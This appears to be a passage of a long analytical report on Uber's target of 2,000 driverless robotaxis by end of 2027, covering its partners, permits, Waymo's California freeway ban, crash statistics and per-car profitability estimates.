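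RTTNews (2026) adds that Uber and its fleet partners will own and operate the cars. In Austin and Atlanta, by contrast, Waymo owns its Jaguars and supplies their software, while Uber finds the passengers and handles charging, cleaning and repairs. Uber or a fleet partner will therefore bear the cost of the vehicle when a Lucid is idle, as Waymo does for its Jaguars.

Lucid has delivered more than 100 cars with the hardware, software and passenger equipment for this stage. Infobae, drawing on The Verge, describes all of them as the test fleet, while Engadget says it is unclear whether all of them are in the first tests. The number has not changed much in a year. Newsmax's *Uber Plans San Francisco Robotaxis in Waymo Challenge* (2025) reported in October 2025 that work on more than 100 self-driving Lucids was already under way on the roads. The newer cars have better equipment, but the fleet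 is still no larger than a test fleet.

Uber's order is much larger, at no fewer than 35,000 vehicles, up from 20,000 in the original agreement. It covers both the Gravity and a midsize model that Lucid has yet to launch. Infobae puts Uber's financial commitment to Nuro at about $500 million, the same as its commitment to Lucid. The order runs over several years, with no published figure for 2027. If Uber counts Waymo's cars toward its target and Lucid alone supplies the other 500 that Uber needs in the United States, Lucid would have to deliver about 400 more in 2027, just over 1 percent of the order.

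The service will start in a smaller area than some headlines suggest. The four test cities, Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, are in Silicon Valley, roughly 50 kilometres or more south of San Francisco, where Engadget's title places the tests. The companies plan to extend testing to other Bay Area cities in 2027, and passengers are due to get access in the first quarter of that year, a little later than first planned. Houston follows later in 2027. The cars there still have operators, so Houston will add to Uber's driverless count only if the companies remove the operators by December 2027.

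### Las Vegas and Texas

Las Vegas is the first city where Uber offers driverless cars from two competing partners. Motional, which is majority-owned by Hyundai Motor Group, began carrying Uber passengers there in March 2026 with operators in its Ioniq 5s. On 2 December the companies said they were removing the operators.

According to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*, a customer who orders an UberX, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort may get a driverless Ioniq 5 at no extra charge, and can ask for a human driver instead. Passengers can reach Motional's support staff in Las Vegas through the app or a screen in the car, whereas Uber is taking on passenger support for the Lucids. The cars serve the downtown area, certain pickup points on the Strip, and popular shopping and entertainment sites. Motional plans to expand this area, starting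 where demand is highest.

Zoox recently joined Uber in the same city with a vehicle that has no steering wheel or pedals and seats passengers facing each other. A safety operator couldn't take over in the usual way, so every Zoox that Uber can offer to passengers is driverless from the start. Zoox had just received approval to expand its robotaxi operations when Khosrowshahi spoke in August.

Having two suppliers in one city gives Uber some protection if either withdraws or has to stop, but the suppliers compete for the same passengers. Grayson Brulte, founder of the consultancy The Road to Autonomy, asked in an Axios interview quoted by Infobae whether Nuro would become Uber's "favourite son" among partners such as Motional and Zoox. Uber owns part of Nuro and must find buyers for its cars. An idle Lucid costs Uber more than an idle Zoox, so Uber has a reason to send the next customer to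 the Lucid wherever both are available.

Neither Motional nor Zoox has a published target for its Uber fleet in 2027. If Uber counts Waymo, and Lucid contributes its current 100 cars, the other American partners need to supply about 400 driverless vehicles. Many of them might run in Las Vegas, but the current service area there is small, and too many cars would leave each with too few rides.

More robotaxis could come from Dallas, where Avride, an American developer backed by Uber and Nebius, launched in December 2025 with safety operators in its Ioniq 5s. Uber will count these cars once the operators leave. In neighbouring Arlington, Uber's partner is May Mobility, an American company that fits its software to Toyota Sienna minivans. The Fly's *Uber sees AV deployments in at least 10 cities* quoted Uber in November 2025 as naming both cities, along with the Bay Area and Los Angeles, in its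 expansion plans for 2026 and 2027.

### The thousand cars abroad

Outside the United States, Uber depends on different companies, most of them Chinese. WeRide supplies Uber in the Gulf. Baidu and Pony.ai are entering Europe with Uber, and Momenta is due to work in Munich. Wayve, a British company, is the main exception. Starting with model year 2027, a US rule bars Chinese driving software from connected vehicles, so Uber can't make up a shortage in Texas with spare cars from Abu Dhabi.

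The Gulf had the earliest start. WeRide joined Uber in Abu Dhabi in December 2024 and began carrying passengers without operators on board in November 2025, at first in a limited part of the city. Its service in Riyadh opened with operators on board. Uber planned to add Dubai in 2026 or 2027, with both WeRide and Baidu as possible suppliers. The region would be the natural place for a large part of the foreign fleet, but the conflict in the Middle East has weakened the market. *Uber Quartalszahlen* reports that the fighting took about 0.75 percentage points off growth in Uber's ride bookings in the third quarter, and that Uber expected a loss of about one point in the fourth.

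London is the most important European city in the plan. Uber already offered limited autonomous services there in early November, according to Diario Financiero, which doesn't name the developer or say whether operators were on board. The developer was probably Wayve, which Uber had named for a London launch in August, shortly after it received a British permit. Baidu was to follow by the end of the year. Because the London cars may carry operators, it is unclear how many of them are in the 700, if any.

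Some of Uber's partnerships leave suppliers free to work with other companies. Baidu's original agreement with Uber covered Asia and the Middle East, while it planned to enter Germany and Britain through Uber's competitor Lyft, Newsmax reported in 2025. Baidu is now preparing to serve London on Uber as well. WeRide has entered Denmark with GreenMobility, a Danish shared-mobility company, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* in August. A developer with a few hundred cars can choose among several apps, so the size of its fleet is weak evidence of how many cars Uber will get.

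In Zagreb, Uber is working with Pony.ai and Verne, a Croatian robotaxi company. Zagreb has fewer than a million inhabitants, so even a successful service there would probably need only a small fleet. Tokyo is far larger, and Wayve was due to launch there in 2026 using the Nissan Leaf. New services usually begin with human operators in the cars, and a launch in December 2026 would leave a year to remove them in time for the cars to count toward Uber's 2,000.

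Momenta's status is the least certain. Uber and Momenta announced in September 2025 that they would start testing in Munich in 2026, and Uber included the city in its plans that November. Khosrowshahi left Munich out when he listed the launches planned for the rest of 2026, but said there might be others. Munich could still open in 2027, but no published evidence so far points to a large driverless fleet there by the end of that year.

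### Rivian, Volkswagen and Nvidia

Some of Uber's largest agreements will contribute little or nothing by the deadline.

Rivian's cars are due on Uber in San Francisco and Miami in 2028, so none of the 10,000 that Uber or its fleet partners have agreed to buy should be among the 2,000 planned by the end of 2027.

Volkswagen and Uber chose Los Angeles for the first robotaxi version of the ID. Buzz, an electric van, and planned to start with operators on board. The vans could count toward the 2,000 from 2027 at the earliest, once they run without those operators.

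Cars with Nvidia's technology could also count toward the 2,000 from 2027, when Uber expects to have them in Los Angeles and San Francisco, though the expansion to 28 cities runs into 2028. They too will start with operators. In October 2025, Uber and Nvidia spoke of 100,000 robotaxis beginning in 2027, but that number is more an ambition for the following years. PYMNTS's *Uber Looks to AI and Autonomous Vehicles to Drive Next-Gen Growth* puts the first batch from the carmaker Stellantis at 5,000 vehicles on Nvidia's Hyperion platform, a standard set of computers and sensors for self-driving cars. That is two and a half times Uber's target for 2027, so Uber evidently expects few of those cars to be driverless and on its app by then.

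Those three agreements matter much more for Uber's eventual goal of 120,000 vehicles than for its 2027 target. To meet that target, Uber needs modest numbers of vehicles from partners that are already on the road or close to it.

### Nine cities, 15 cities and 20

Uber offered autonomous rides in nine cities in early November 2026. Diario Financiero names only Austin, Atlanta and London. Las Vegas and Dallas had opened since the previous autumn, and Abu Dhabi and Riyadh had service by November 2025. If all seven were still running, the most likely candidates for the other two are Dubai and Arlington.

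Uber aims to have robotaxis in 15 cities by the end of 2026. Diario Financiero writes that it plans to add up to 15 cities to its existing nine, which would make 24, but Khosrowshahi in August and *Uber Quartalszahlen*, in its account of the November results, both give 15 as the total. A year earlier, Uber had promised at least ten. With eight weeks left in 2026, it was in nine cities, one short of the earlier target and six short of the newer one.

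The launches Uber has named are not enough to reach its target. Khosrowshahi listed six in August, but they would open only four new cities: the Bay Area, London, Tokyo and Zagreb. Two of the six were in London, and one was in Las Vegas, where Uber already had Motional's robotaxis. London has opened, and the Bay Area has moved to 2027. Tokyo and Zagreb would bring Uber's total from nine cities to 11 at most, so it needs at least four others by 31 December. Some could open with only a few cars and with operators on board.

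The plan for about 20 cities at the end of 2027 is stricter, because it counts only driverless cars. In early December 2026, driverless cars were clearly carrying Uber passengers only in Austin, Atlanta, Las Vegas and Abu Dhabi, with London uncertain. Uber has little more than a year to go from four or five cities to about 20. The table at the start of this section lists 15 cities, so Uber would need driverless service in all of them and in about five others for which it has yet to name a partner and a date.

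Most of these cities would have small fleets. Waymo averages about 250 cars in each of its two Uber cities. If Uber counts those cars toward its 2,000, the other 1,500 would average about 83 per city across 18 cities, fewer than the Lucids already delivered for the Bay Area. Uber could also reach 2,000 with larger fleets in fewer cities. It would then have to remove operators in fewer cities, but each fleet would need enough passengers to keep it busy.

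## Can Uber reach 2,000 by the end of 2027?

Uber could have 2,000 fully driverless vehicles on its app by 31 December 2027, but it will more likely get there some months late. Going from 700 to 2,000 in twelve months means adding about 108 cars a month, more than three times the average so far. Uber has enough cars on order, but removing the safety operators will take longer than getting the cars. Each partner does this city by city, once its software is good enough and regulators agree.

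### The pace so far

Uber rarely publishes the size of its driverless fleet, so the fleet's past growth can only be estimated. Waymo's cars first carried Uber passengers in Austin in March 2025. If Uber has 700 driverless vehicles at the end of 2026, it will have added about 32 a month over those 22 months.

Uber's only earlier figure comes from its *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026), published in February, which reported "hundreds" of autonomous vehicles in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo had more than 500 there by November. If "hundreds" meant at least 200, Waymo added at most roughly 300 cars in nine months, or about 33 a month.

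The target looks easier when expressed as a growth rate. If Uber began 2026 with about 250 driverless cars, which is consistent with "hundreds", its fleet grew by a factor of 2.8 during the year, and reaching 2,000 would require growing by about the same factor again.

But the growth in 2027 has to come from companies other than Waymo. If 500 of the 700 are Waymo's, the other partners will have supplied about 200 since November 2025, when the first of them went driverless. That is about 15 a month, and they would need to add seven times as many a month in 2027.

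Uber also won't add cars at an even pace. Its largest new American service, which uses Lucid cars with Nuro's software, may not open to the public until the end of March. If Uber added no cars before then, it would need to add 144 a month for the rest of the year to reach 2,000.

Manufacturing is less of a worry. Uber's order for at least 35,000 Lucids runs over six years, according to *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026). That averages nearly 490 cars a month, more than four times what Uber needs from all its partners together. New production starts slowly, and UA.News reported in late November that Lucid was still some weeks from building the first cars for the commercial fleet. But even a tenth of the average rate would supply almost half the cars Uber needs each month.

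### Uber's record on city targets

The 2,000 robotaxis are Uber's first public target for a driverless fleet with a near deadline, so its record consists mostly of promises about how many cities would have autonomous vehicles. In November 2025, Uber expected to have them on its app in "at least 10 cities by the end of 2026", as quoted by TipRanks. Three months later it raised this to "as many as 15", split roughly evenly between American and foreign cities.

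The change from "at least 10" to "as many as 15" replaced a minimum with a maximum. In August, when seven cities were live, Uber kept "as many as" in its prepared remarks. On the call that day, Khosrowshahi left it out, and Hindustan Times reported the target as "at least 15".

Uber had robotaxis in nine cities by early November, after adding only two in three months. Launching in either Tokyo or Zagreb would bring it to ten, so it will probably reach the number it promised in 2025 but not the higher number that replaced it in 2026.

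Several launch dates have also moved. S&P Global Mobility listed Hong Kong, Houston, Madrid and Zurich among Uber's expansion plans for 2026, along with Volkswagen's vans in Los Angeles. In August, Khosrowshahi included none of the five when he named launches for the rest of the year. Houston and Los Angeles are now planned for 2027.

This is a fair record for a new technology, but the city targets were easier to meet than the fleet target, because a city counted toward them even if it had only a few cars with operators on board.

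### No target of 100,000 for 2027

Under its plan with Nvidia, Uber would start expanding its autonomous fleet in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Uber Plans 2026 Debut For Driverless Taxis In Bay Area* explains that the fleet would "eventually" reach 100,000. Some reports treat 2027 as the deadline for that number, which would make the 2,000 target look like a large cut. S&P Global Mobility, for example, wrote that Uber "intends to grow its global autonomous fleet to 100,000 vehicles by 2027". The mistake is easy to make because the Asianet article's summary describes "a fleet of 100,000 autonomous vehicles worldwide, starting in 2027".

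The announcement left questions about the timetable. On the November 2025 earnings call, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked when the 100,000 vehicles would arrive and who would own them, according to AlphaStreet's transcript.

S&P Global Mobility's own forecast also rules out the larger figure. It expects worldwide sales of Level 4 vehicles for services such as robotaxis to rise from fewer than 10,000 in 2025 to roughly 500,000 in 2035. Growth at a constant annual rate would give at most about 22,000 sales in 2027 across all companies. Uber's additional 1,300 cars would be about 6 percent of that, a plausible share for a company with this many partners.

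### How the Lucid launch slipped

The Lucid project gives the best-documented example of how long it takes to get from an announcement to a paying passenger.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Uber, Lucid and Nuro announce the project and plan to launch in a major American city in 2026 |
| September 2025 | Lucid delivers the first Gravity cars with Nuro's equipment |
| December 2025 | Nuro begins tests with safety operators in the Bay Area and Houston |
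| May 2026 | California permits Nuro to test the car without an operator |
| June 2026 | The companies still plan to open in the Bay Area in 2026 |
| 24 November 2026 | Driverless tests begin on public roads, and the launch moves to 2027 |
| Next | Uber's employees ride in the driverless cars |
| First quarter of 2027 | The service opens to the public in the Bay Area |
| Later in 2027 | The service opens in Houston |

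Nuro began driverless tests on public roads six months after it received a permit for them in May. During the year it ran empty cars on a closed course in Las Vegas, where it staged situations such as pedestrians crossing and other drivers failing to give way, and it ran large numbers of simulations. Nuro evidently wasn't ready to use the permit sooner, so faster approval would not have saved much time at that stage.

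Andrew Chapin, Nuro's chief operating officer, told Axios that the company needed to refine the product and complete its final permits. Infobae quotes him as calling the delay a small shift. That description is reasonable for the Lucid project, because Uber promised in February to launch its own Bay Area service within 12 months, and a January launch would still meet that deadline.

The fleet target leaves less room for delay. If a service that Uber plans to open in the last quarter of 2027 slipped by the same three months, it would add nothing to the year-end count. Houston, due only "later in 2027", is the obvious example.

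### The permissions the Lucids still need

California splits the decision between two regulators. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates companies that carry passengers for money, decides whether the public may ride in it and whether the company may charge.

The DMV has separate permits for testing with an operator, testing without one, and deployment, which means regular service. The Commission lets companies charge passengers in its deployment programmes but not in its pilot programmes. A company that wants to sell driverless rides needs deployment permission from both agencies.

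Nuro is partway through the approval process. De Boer reports in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Hit Bay Area Roads Without a Safety Driver* that Nuro's DMV permit allows driverless testing by day and night in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties. Infobae adds that Nuro is also allowed to carry passengers with a safety operator on board. Before Uber can charge for rides in a driverless Lucid, the DMV has to approve the car for deployment and the Commission has to authorise paid driverless service.

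According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have permission to test with a driver and six have permission to test without one. Only three have ever received a driverless deployment permit, and one of them, General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, lost it. Nuro received a deployment permit in 2020 for delivery vehicles, so it knows the process, but a passenger service in a new car needs its own approval.

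In the most recent comparable case, the Commission's approval came almost nine months after the DMV's. The DMV approved a larger service area and a new vehicle for Waymo on 21 November 2025. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* then asked the Commission to approve a safety plan for both, and the Commission did so on 14 August 2026, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The plan was dated January, so the Commission's own review took about seven months at most.

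If Nuro received its DMV approval in early December 2026 and then waited nine months, paid driverless rides would begin in September 2027. The wait may be shorter, because Nuro could begin in a few towns, whereas Waymo was asking for large parts of Northern and Southern California, and parts of Nuro's applications may already be under review. But the end of March is only 18 weeks after the first driverless tests, so a first-quarter start leaves little room for delay at either agency.

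Uber could also open on time without every permit. It could put operators back in the cars, but those cars would not count towards the 2,000. Or it could offer free driverless rides under a pilot permit, as Zoox did in San Francisco in 2025. Uber would probably count those cars, because its target is for fully driverless vehicles "on Uber" and does not require paid rides. If paid rides started in September, Uber would still have three months to enlarge the fleet, so a late permit would make the target harder to reach but not impossible.

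### Texas, Zoox and the federal rules

Texas requires less of robotaxi companies than California does, and it bars cities from making their own rules. It had no permit for driverless cars until spring 2026, when a 2025 state law began requiring companies to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. They must certify, among other things, that the car can obey traffic law, record data and bring itself to a safe stop if the system fails. The state can suspend a company that endangers the public. Unlike California, Texas does not require a second review of each robotaxi service.

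Uber's partners in Texas are still not driverless, despite the state's easier rules. Almost a year after Avride launched in Dallas, Bloomberg named only Waymo and Zoox as providing rides without operators in the United States, according to UA.News's summary of its report. Avride's software is a more likely cause of the delay than the state's rules, since companies can certify for themselves that they meet most of the requirements.

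The federal government doesn't license robotaxi services, but it does set safety standards for new cars, and some of those standards assume a human driver. The Lucid Gravity has a steering wheel and pedals and meets those standards. Zoox's vehicle has neither, so Zoox needed an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In late July 2026 the agency allowed Zoox to deploy thousands of the vehicles and charge for rides, The Daily Upside reported. The usual legal limit for such exemptions is 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. Zoox could supply Uber's whole American shortfall within that limit, though it also has its own app to serve.

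The agency can also investigate cars already on the road and press for recalls. It opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

Some of the largest American markets are closed to robotaxis through the end of 2027. In February, Uber said that New York, Boston and Chicago lacked permissive rules and that it expected reform to take "several more years, at minimum". New York alone accounts for more than 10 percent of Uber's American trips. Uber therefore has to put about 1,000 driverless cars in the remaining cities, where most of its partners are also competing for passengers.

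### London and Abu Dhabi

Transport for London, the city's transport authority, approved 15 Ford Mustang Mach-Es for Wayve's London service in August, each with a supervising driver, Hindustan Times reported. The cars have private hire vehicle licences, which ordinary minicabs also need. TTNews notes that driverless operation would require a different licence and further approvals. Because the cars still have drivers, London probably contributes nothing to the 700. Even if Wayve removed the drivers, its 15 cars would make up less than 1 percent of the 2,000.

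Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets up a full licensing system, which the government plans to bring into force in the second half of 2027. Before then, companies can apply for permits to run pilot services without a driver, but in London they also need Transport for London's consent. Uber could have some driverless cars in London by December 2027, but a fleet of several hundred would require approvals, new cars and a change in how the service operates, all within a few months.

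A supportive government can make the last step much faster. In Abu Dhabi, WeRide got permission for a commercial driverless service in autumn 2025, and within weeks its cars were carrying Uber passengers without operators.

The supervised stage usually takes Uber's newer partners most of a year. WeRide took 11 months in Abu Dhabi to go from its first Uber passengers to its first driverless trips, and Motional took nine in Las Vegas. Nuro tested for nearly 12 months without public passengers before it removed its operators. By late November, Avride had been carrying passengers in Dallas for more than 11 months and still had operators on board. Waymo and Zoox can open without operators because they completed the supervised stage elsewhere first.

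A partner that opens in a new city with operators after about the end of March 2027, nine months before the deadline, will probably not have driverless cars there in time. Tokyo and Zagreb would meet that cut-off if they open in December 2026. Munich and the Volkswagen and Nvidia launches in Los Angeles may well miss it. The wait for driverless cars could be shorter in a partner's second or third city, which is Uber's best hope in Riyadh, Dubai and Houston.

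This makes running 1,000 driverless cars abroad the hardest part of the plan. Most of them would have to run in the Gulf, because the cars in London are still supervised and service in Tokyo and Zagreb has not yet opened.

### California's order to Waymo

Regulators can restrict where a company operates even after it has a permit. On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It made the order public on 17 November.

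The order followed two incidents in the Bay Area. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. The DMV's spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said that Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated entries into construction zones where people were working (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions.

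The DMV acted partly because an earlier repair had failed. Similar incidents in the spring led Waymo to stop freeway rides in May and recall nearly 3,900 cars in June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the cars returned to highways in July. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV noted the November incidents came after those corrections.

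The order covers passenger service and driverless testing on California's freeways, but Waymo may still use ordinary streets. It has no end date, and Waymo must show that its cars can recognise and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it can return to freeways there. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority, so UA.News is wrong to attribute the entire national withdrawal to the order. By early December there was no report that the DMV had lifted the restriction or that Waymo had resumed freeway rides elsewhere.

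The order does not directly change Uber's count. It applies only to Waymo, and Waymo's cars for Uber are in Texas and Georgia. Austin is the only Uber city where passengers lost freeway rides. The cars there still count as driverless vehicles, though they are less useful for long trips. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that airport trips are "a huge fraction of the value" Waymo could gain, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Airport trips make up 15 percent of Uber's ride bookings.

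A problem on city streets would be far more serious. All of Waymo's cars run essentially the same software, so if it mishandles a situation, the company may have to withdraw every car that could meet that situation. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta during extreme weather in May, after some of its cars had driven into flooded areas. During winter storms in January, Uber removed autonomous vehicles from its app in Austin, Atlanta and Dallas at its partners' request. These pauses were short, but a long one late in 2027 could take a quarter of the 2,000 robotaxis Uber is aiming for off the road.

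California can also now intervene more precisely. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes rules that let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Nuro's cars will be subject to the same rules, so their remote supervisors will have to be ready for such calls from the first day.

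### What the crash figures cover

Waymo's cars appear to crash much less often than human drivers do, despite the trouble on freeways. In its latest figures, the company itself reports 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injuries, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Waymo gets such figures by comparing its crash rate per mile driven with nobody behind the wheel to an estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas.

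The весak part of this method is the estimate for human drivers. Police records miss many minor crashes, so analysts have to adjust for unreported ones and compare with human driving on similar roads. The result is most reliable for serious crashes, which are usually reported but are also the rarest.

An insurance study from December 2024 avoids some of these problems. Researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injury, compared with an expected 78 and 26 at the human rate. Liability claims reflect responsibility better than crash counts do, because a car hit from behind does not usually lead to a claim against its own insurer. But two injury claims is a small number, the study predates Waymo's public freeway service, and the company's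 own staff worked on it.

The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more of them on the road, but that its crash rate per million miles is falling. If Uber's fleet nearly triples in 2027, its total number of crashes will probably rise too, even if the software improves.

None of this evidence shows how safe a Lucid with Nuro's software will be, because a crash rate applies to a particular system on particular roads. Nuro's training data, sensor arrangement and procedures for remote staff all differ from Waymo's. Even Waymo's own record does not transfer fully from one kind of road to another. Its cars drove into freeway construction zones despite their low overall crash rate.

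Nuro can't build a comparable record quickly with a fleet of about 100 cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, started from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If self-driving cars were exactly that dangerous, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be e^(−1.09*n*/100,000,000), which falls to 5 percent at about 275 million miles. A company therefore needs that many miles without a death to say with 95 percent confidence that its cars are safer than the human average. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

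By comparison, all the companies testing in California drove a combined 4.2 million miles without a driver in the year to November 2025, according to the Assembly's paper. Injuries and minor collisions are much more common than deaths, so Nuro could gather useful evidence about them within a year or two of regular service. For the launch, regulators will have to rely on simulations, closed-course tests and a modest number of road miles. That gives them a reason to allow only small fleets in small areas at first, which would make it harder for Uber to add the 108 cars a month it needs.

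### What has to happen

Uber can help with most of the conditions for reaching 2,000, but others make the final decision on many of them.

| Condition | Who decides | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo keeps at least 500 cars on Uber | Waymo | More than 500 in Austin and Atlanta |
| Nuro may sell driverless rides in California | The DMV and the Public Utilities Commission | Permission for tests only |
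| Partners remove operators in more cities | Each partner, usually with a regulator | Driverless service in four cities, with London supervised |
| Carmakers deliver enough vehicles | Lucid, Hyundai, Zoox and others | Lucid about to start building its commercial fleet |
| Depots, chargers and staff are ready | Uber and its fleet partners | Under way, with a budget for charging hubs |
| Passengers keep the cars busy | Uber, in part | High use reported in existing cities |
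| No regulator suspends a large fleet | Regulators and the partner concerned | Waymo off freeways but otherwise running |

Uber has the most control over money, depots and the supply of passengers. It can buy Lucids before Nuro has permission to use them all, so that they are available when the permit arrives. It can also prepare charging sites in several cities and decide which partner gets them. Its data-collection unit, AV Labs, may shorten the training of a partner's software. But Uber cannot declare another company's car safe enough to run without a human driver, and letting a financial target influence that decision would be dangerous.

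Uber would reach 2,000 fastest if Waymo sent more cars. Waymo will want a large fleet in Austin and Atlanta when its own app opens there in January 2028. If it builds that fleet during 2027, the new cars could serve Uber's passengers first. If Waymo went from 500 cars to 1,000, the other partners would have to add 800 cars, or about 67 a month, instead of 1,300. But Waymo could equally keep the new cars for its other cities until its own app opens, and Uber has little power to stop it.

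Without that help, Uber needs its Bay Area service to open on time, its Las Vegas service to grow and several hundred driverless cars to enter service in the Gulf, all within the year. Each is plausible on its own, and because they depend on different companies and regulators, a delay in one need not delay the others. But Uber has few other launches that could make up for a failure. It is more likely to have between 1,000 and 2,000 robotaxis at the end of 2027 and add the rest in 2028.

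## Can a robotaxi ride earn Uber as much as a ride with a driver?

Today, a robotaxi ride earns Uber less than a ride with a driver. It could earn as much within a few years, but probably only if each car makes more than 20 trips a day and the driving software is fairly cheap. According to Asianet Newsable, Khosrowshahi told CNBC in November 2026 that he expected the two to become equally profitable on Uber. He gave no date, but said this was "certainly going to take time".

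A year earlier, on Uber's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), he had been blunter, telling analysts that autonomous vehicles were losing money and that he didn't expect a profit "for a few years". The newer remark doesn't show that the losses have ended, since a money-losing business also earns less than a profitable one. Together, the two remarks suggest a profit in 2028 or later.

The profit robotaxis have to match is small. In August 2026 Krishnamurthy put the rides business's operating margin at 7.6 percent, according to Uber's transcript. If he meant a share of gross bookings, which is how Uber usually states its margins, the company keeps about $1.29 of a $17 fare after costs. Because robotaxis make so few of Uber's trips, this is effectively the margin on rides with drivers.

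Rides with drivers are also getting cheaper in the United States. In November 2025 Prashanth Mahendra-Rajah, then Uber's finance chief, expected Uber to save hundreds of millions of dollars on insurance and pass the savings on through lower fares. Part of the saving comes from California, which reduced the coverage Uber must buy against uninsured drivers from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per accident. Robotaxis will have to compete with these lower fares.

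### What the driver's share pays for

On an ordinary Uber ride, the driver's share of the fare covers the car, fuel, repairs, the driver's own insurance and the driver's time, including time that brings in no fares, such as waiting between trips, driving to the next pickup and cleaning the car. Drivers also take the car home at night, where parking often costs them nothing extra. Uber doesn't pay for any of this separately.

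The operator of a robotaxi has to pay for a car with sensors and computers, a depot with staff, a remote support team, and insurance against the software's mistakes. It also has to pay for a licence for the driving software unless it wrote the software itself. Like a car with a driver, a robotaxi drives empty to its next passenger, but it also drives empty to chargers and depots. Those empty miles use electricity and wear out tyres, and they add to the software bill if the developer charges by the mile.

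In return, the operator pays no driver, and the car can run for far more hours than a person can drive. Many of the car's costs don't depend on how many trips it makes, so an extra trip costs little.

### One car for one day

Uber has not published the daily cost of a robotaxi, so the example below relies heavily on assumptions. In it, Uber owns the car and runs it in an American city without a safety operator, and each trip covers five miles with a passenger and 2.5 miles empty.

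| Item | Amount | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fare | $17 a trip | A price Khosrowshahi used as an illustration in 2025, not an average |
| Trips | 25 a day | Low end of the range Uber reports |
| Car | $60 a day | $75,000, the middle of Uber's range for the Lucid. Assumes four years of use, no resale value and 8 percent interest |
| Insurance | $40 a day | Assumption |
| Cleaning, parking and depot | $52 a day | Assumption |
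| Remote support | $48 a day | Assumes one worker for every 20 cars, day and night, at $40 an hour |
| Software | $3 a trip | Assumes 40 cents a mile |
| Charging, tyres and repairs | $1.50 a trip | Assumes 20 cents a mile |
| Uber's other costs | $2.50 a trip | Assumption, covering card fees, customer service, marketing and overheads |

The car, insurance, depot and remote support cost $200 a day however many trips the car makes. The other costs come to $7 a trip, which leaves $10 of each fare. A car that makes *n* trips a day earns a profit of 10*n* − 200 dollars, so it breaks even at 20 trips.

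At 25 trips a day, the robotaxi brings in $425 in fares and costs $375, leaving $50, or $2 a trip. Uber would make less, $1.29, on the same fare with a driver. The robotaxi needs 23 trips a day to match that.

| Price of the car | Profit at 15 trips | Profit at 25 trips | Trips to break even | Trips to match a driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $75,000 | −$50 | $50 | 20 | 23 |
| $37,500 | −$20 | $80 | 17 | 20 |

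Halving the car's price to $75,000 saves $30 a day and lowers the break-even point by three trips. Making ten fewer trips a day costs $100, so the cheaper car still loses money at 15 trips. The loss may be a little smaller than the table shows, because a car that makes fewer trips drives fewer miles and could last longer. If its lifespan depended only on mileage, it would lose about $29 a day.

Uber could try to cover the loss by charging more. At 15 trips a day, the $75,000 car needs a fare of $20.33 to break even, compared with $15 at 25 trips. The $17 fare comes from Uber's *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), where Khosrowshahi compared it with a $20 fare and said passengers who see the lower price are more likely to book and more likely to come back days or weeks later. A higher fare could therefore leave the car with even fewer trips.

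The assumptions matter at least as much as the price of the car. The next table changes one assumption at a time and holds the others constant.

| Change | Trips to break even |
|---|---|
| Self-driving equipment adds $30,000 to the price | 23 |
| Each trip needs five empty miles instead of 2.5 | 24 |
| The car lasts two years instead of four | 26 |
| The average fare is $14.30 | 28 |
| Software costs 80 cents a mile instead of 40 | 29 |
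| One remote worker looks after five cars instead of 20 | 35 |

The $14.30 is roughly what customers spend per trip on Uber worldwide, according to the bookings and trip numbers in Uber's third-quarter results. That average includes meal deliveries and cheap motorcycle rides, so the average American car ride probably costs more.

The software fee is the most important unknown. Doubling it would raise the break-even point by nine trips, while halving the price of the car would lower it by three. Uber has never published what Nuro or any other developer charges.

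Remote support also has a large effect, and its cost should fall as the software improves and each worker can look after more cars. A safety operator on board is far more expensive. At $40 an hour for 16 hours a day, an operator would cost $640, which is more than the car takes in fares, so robotaxis with operators will lose money however busy they are.

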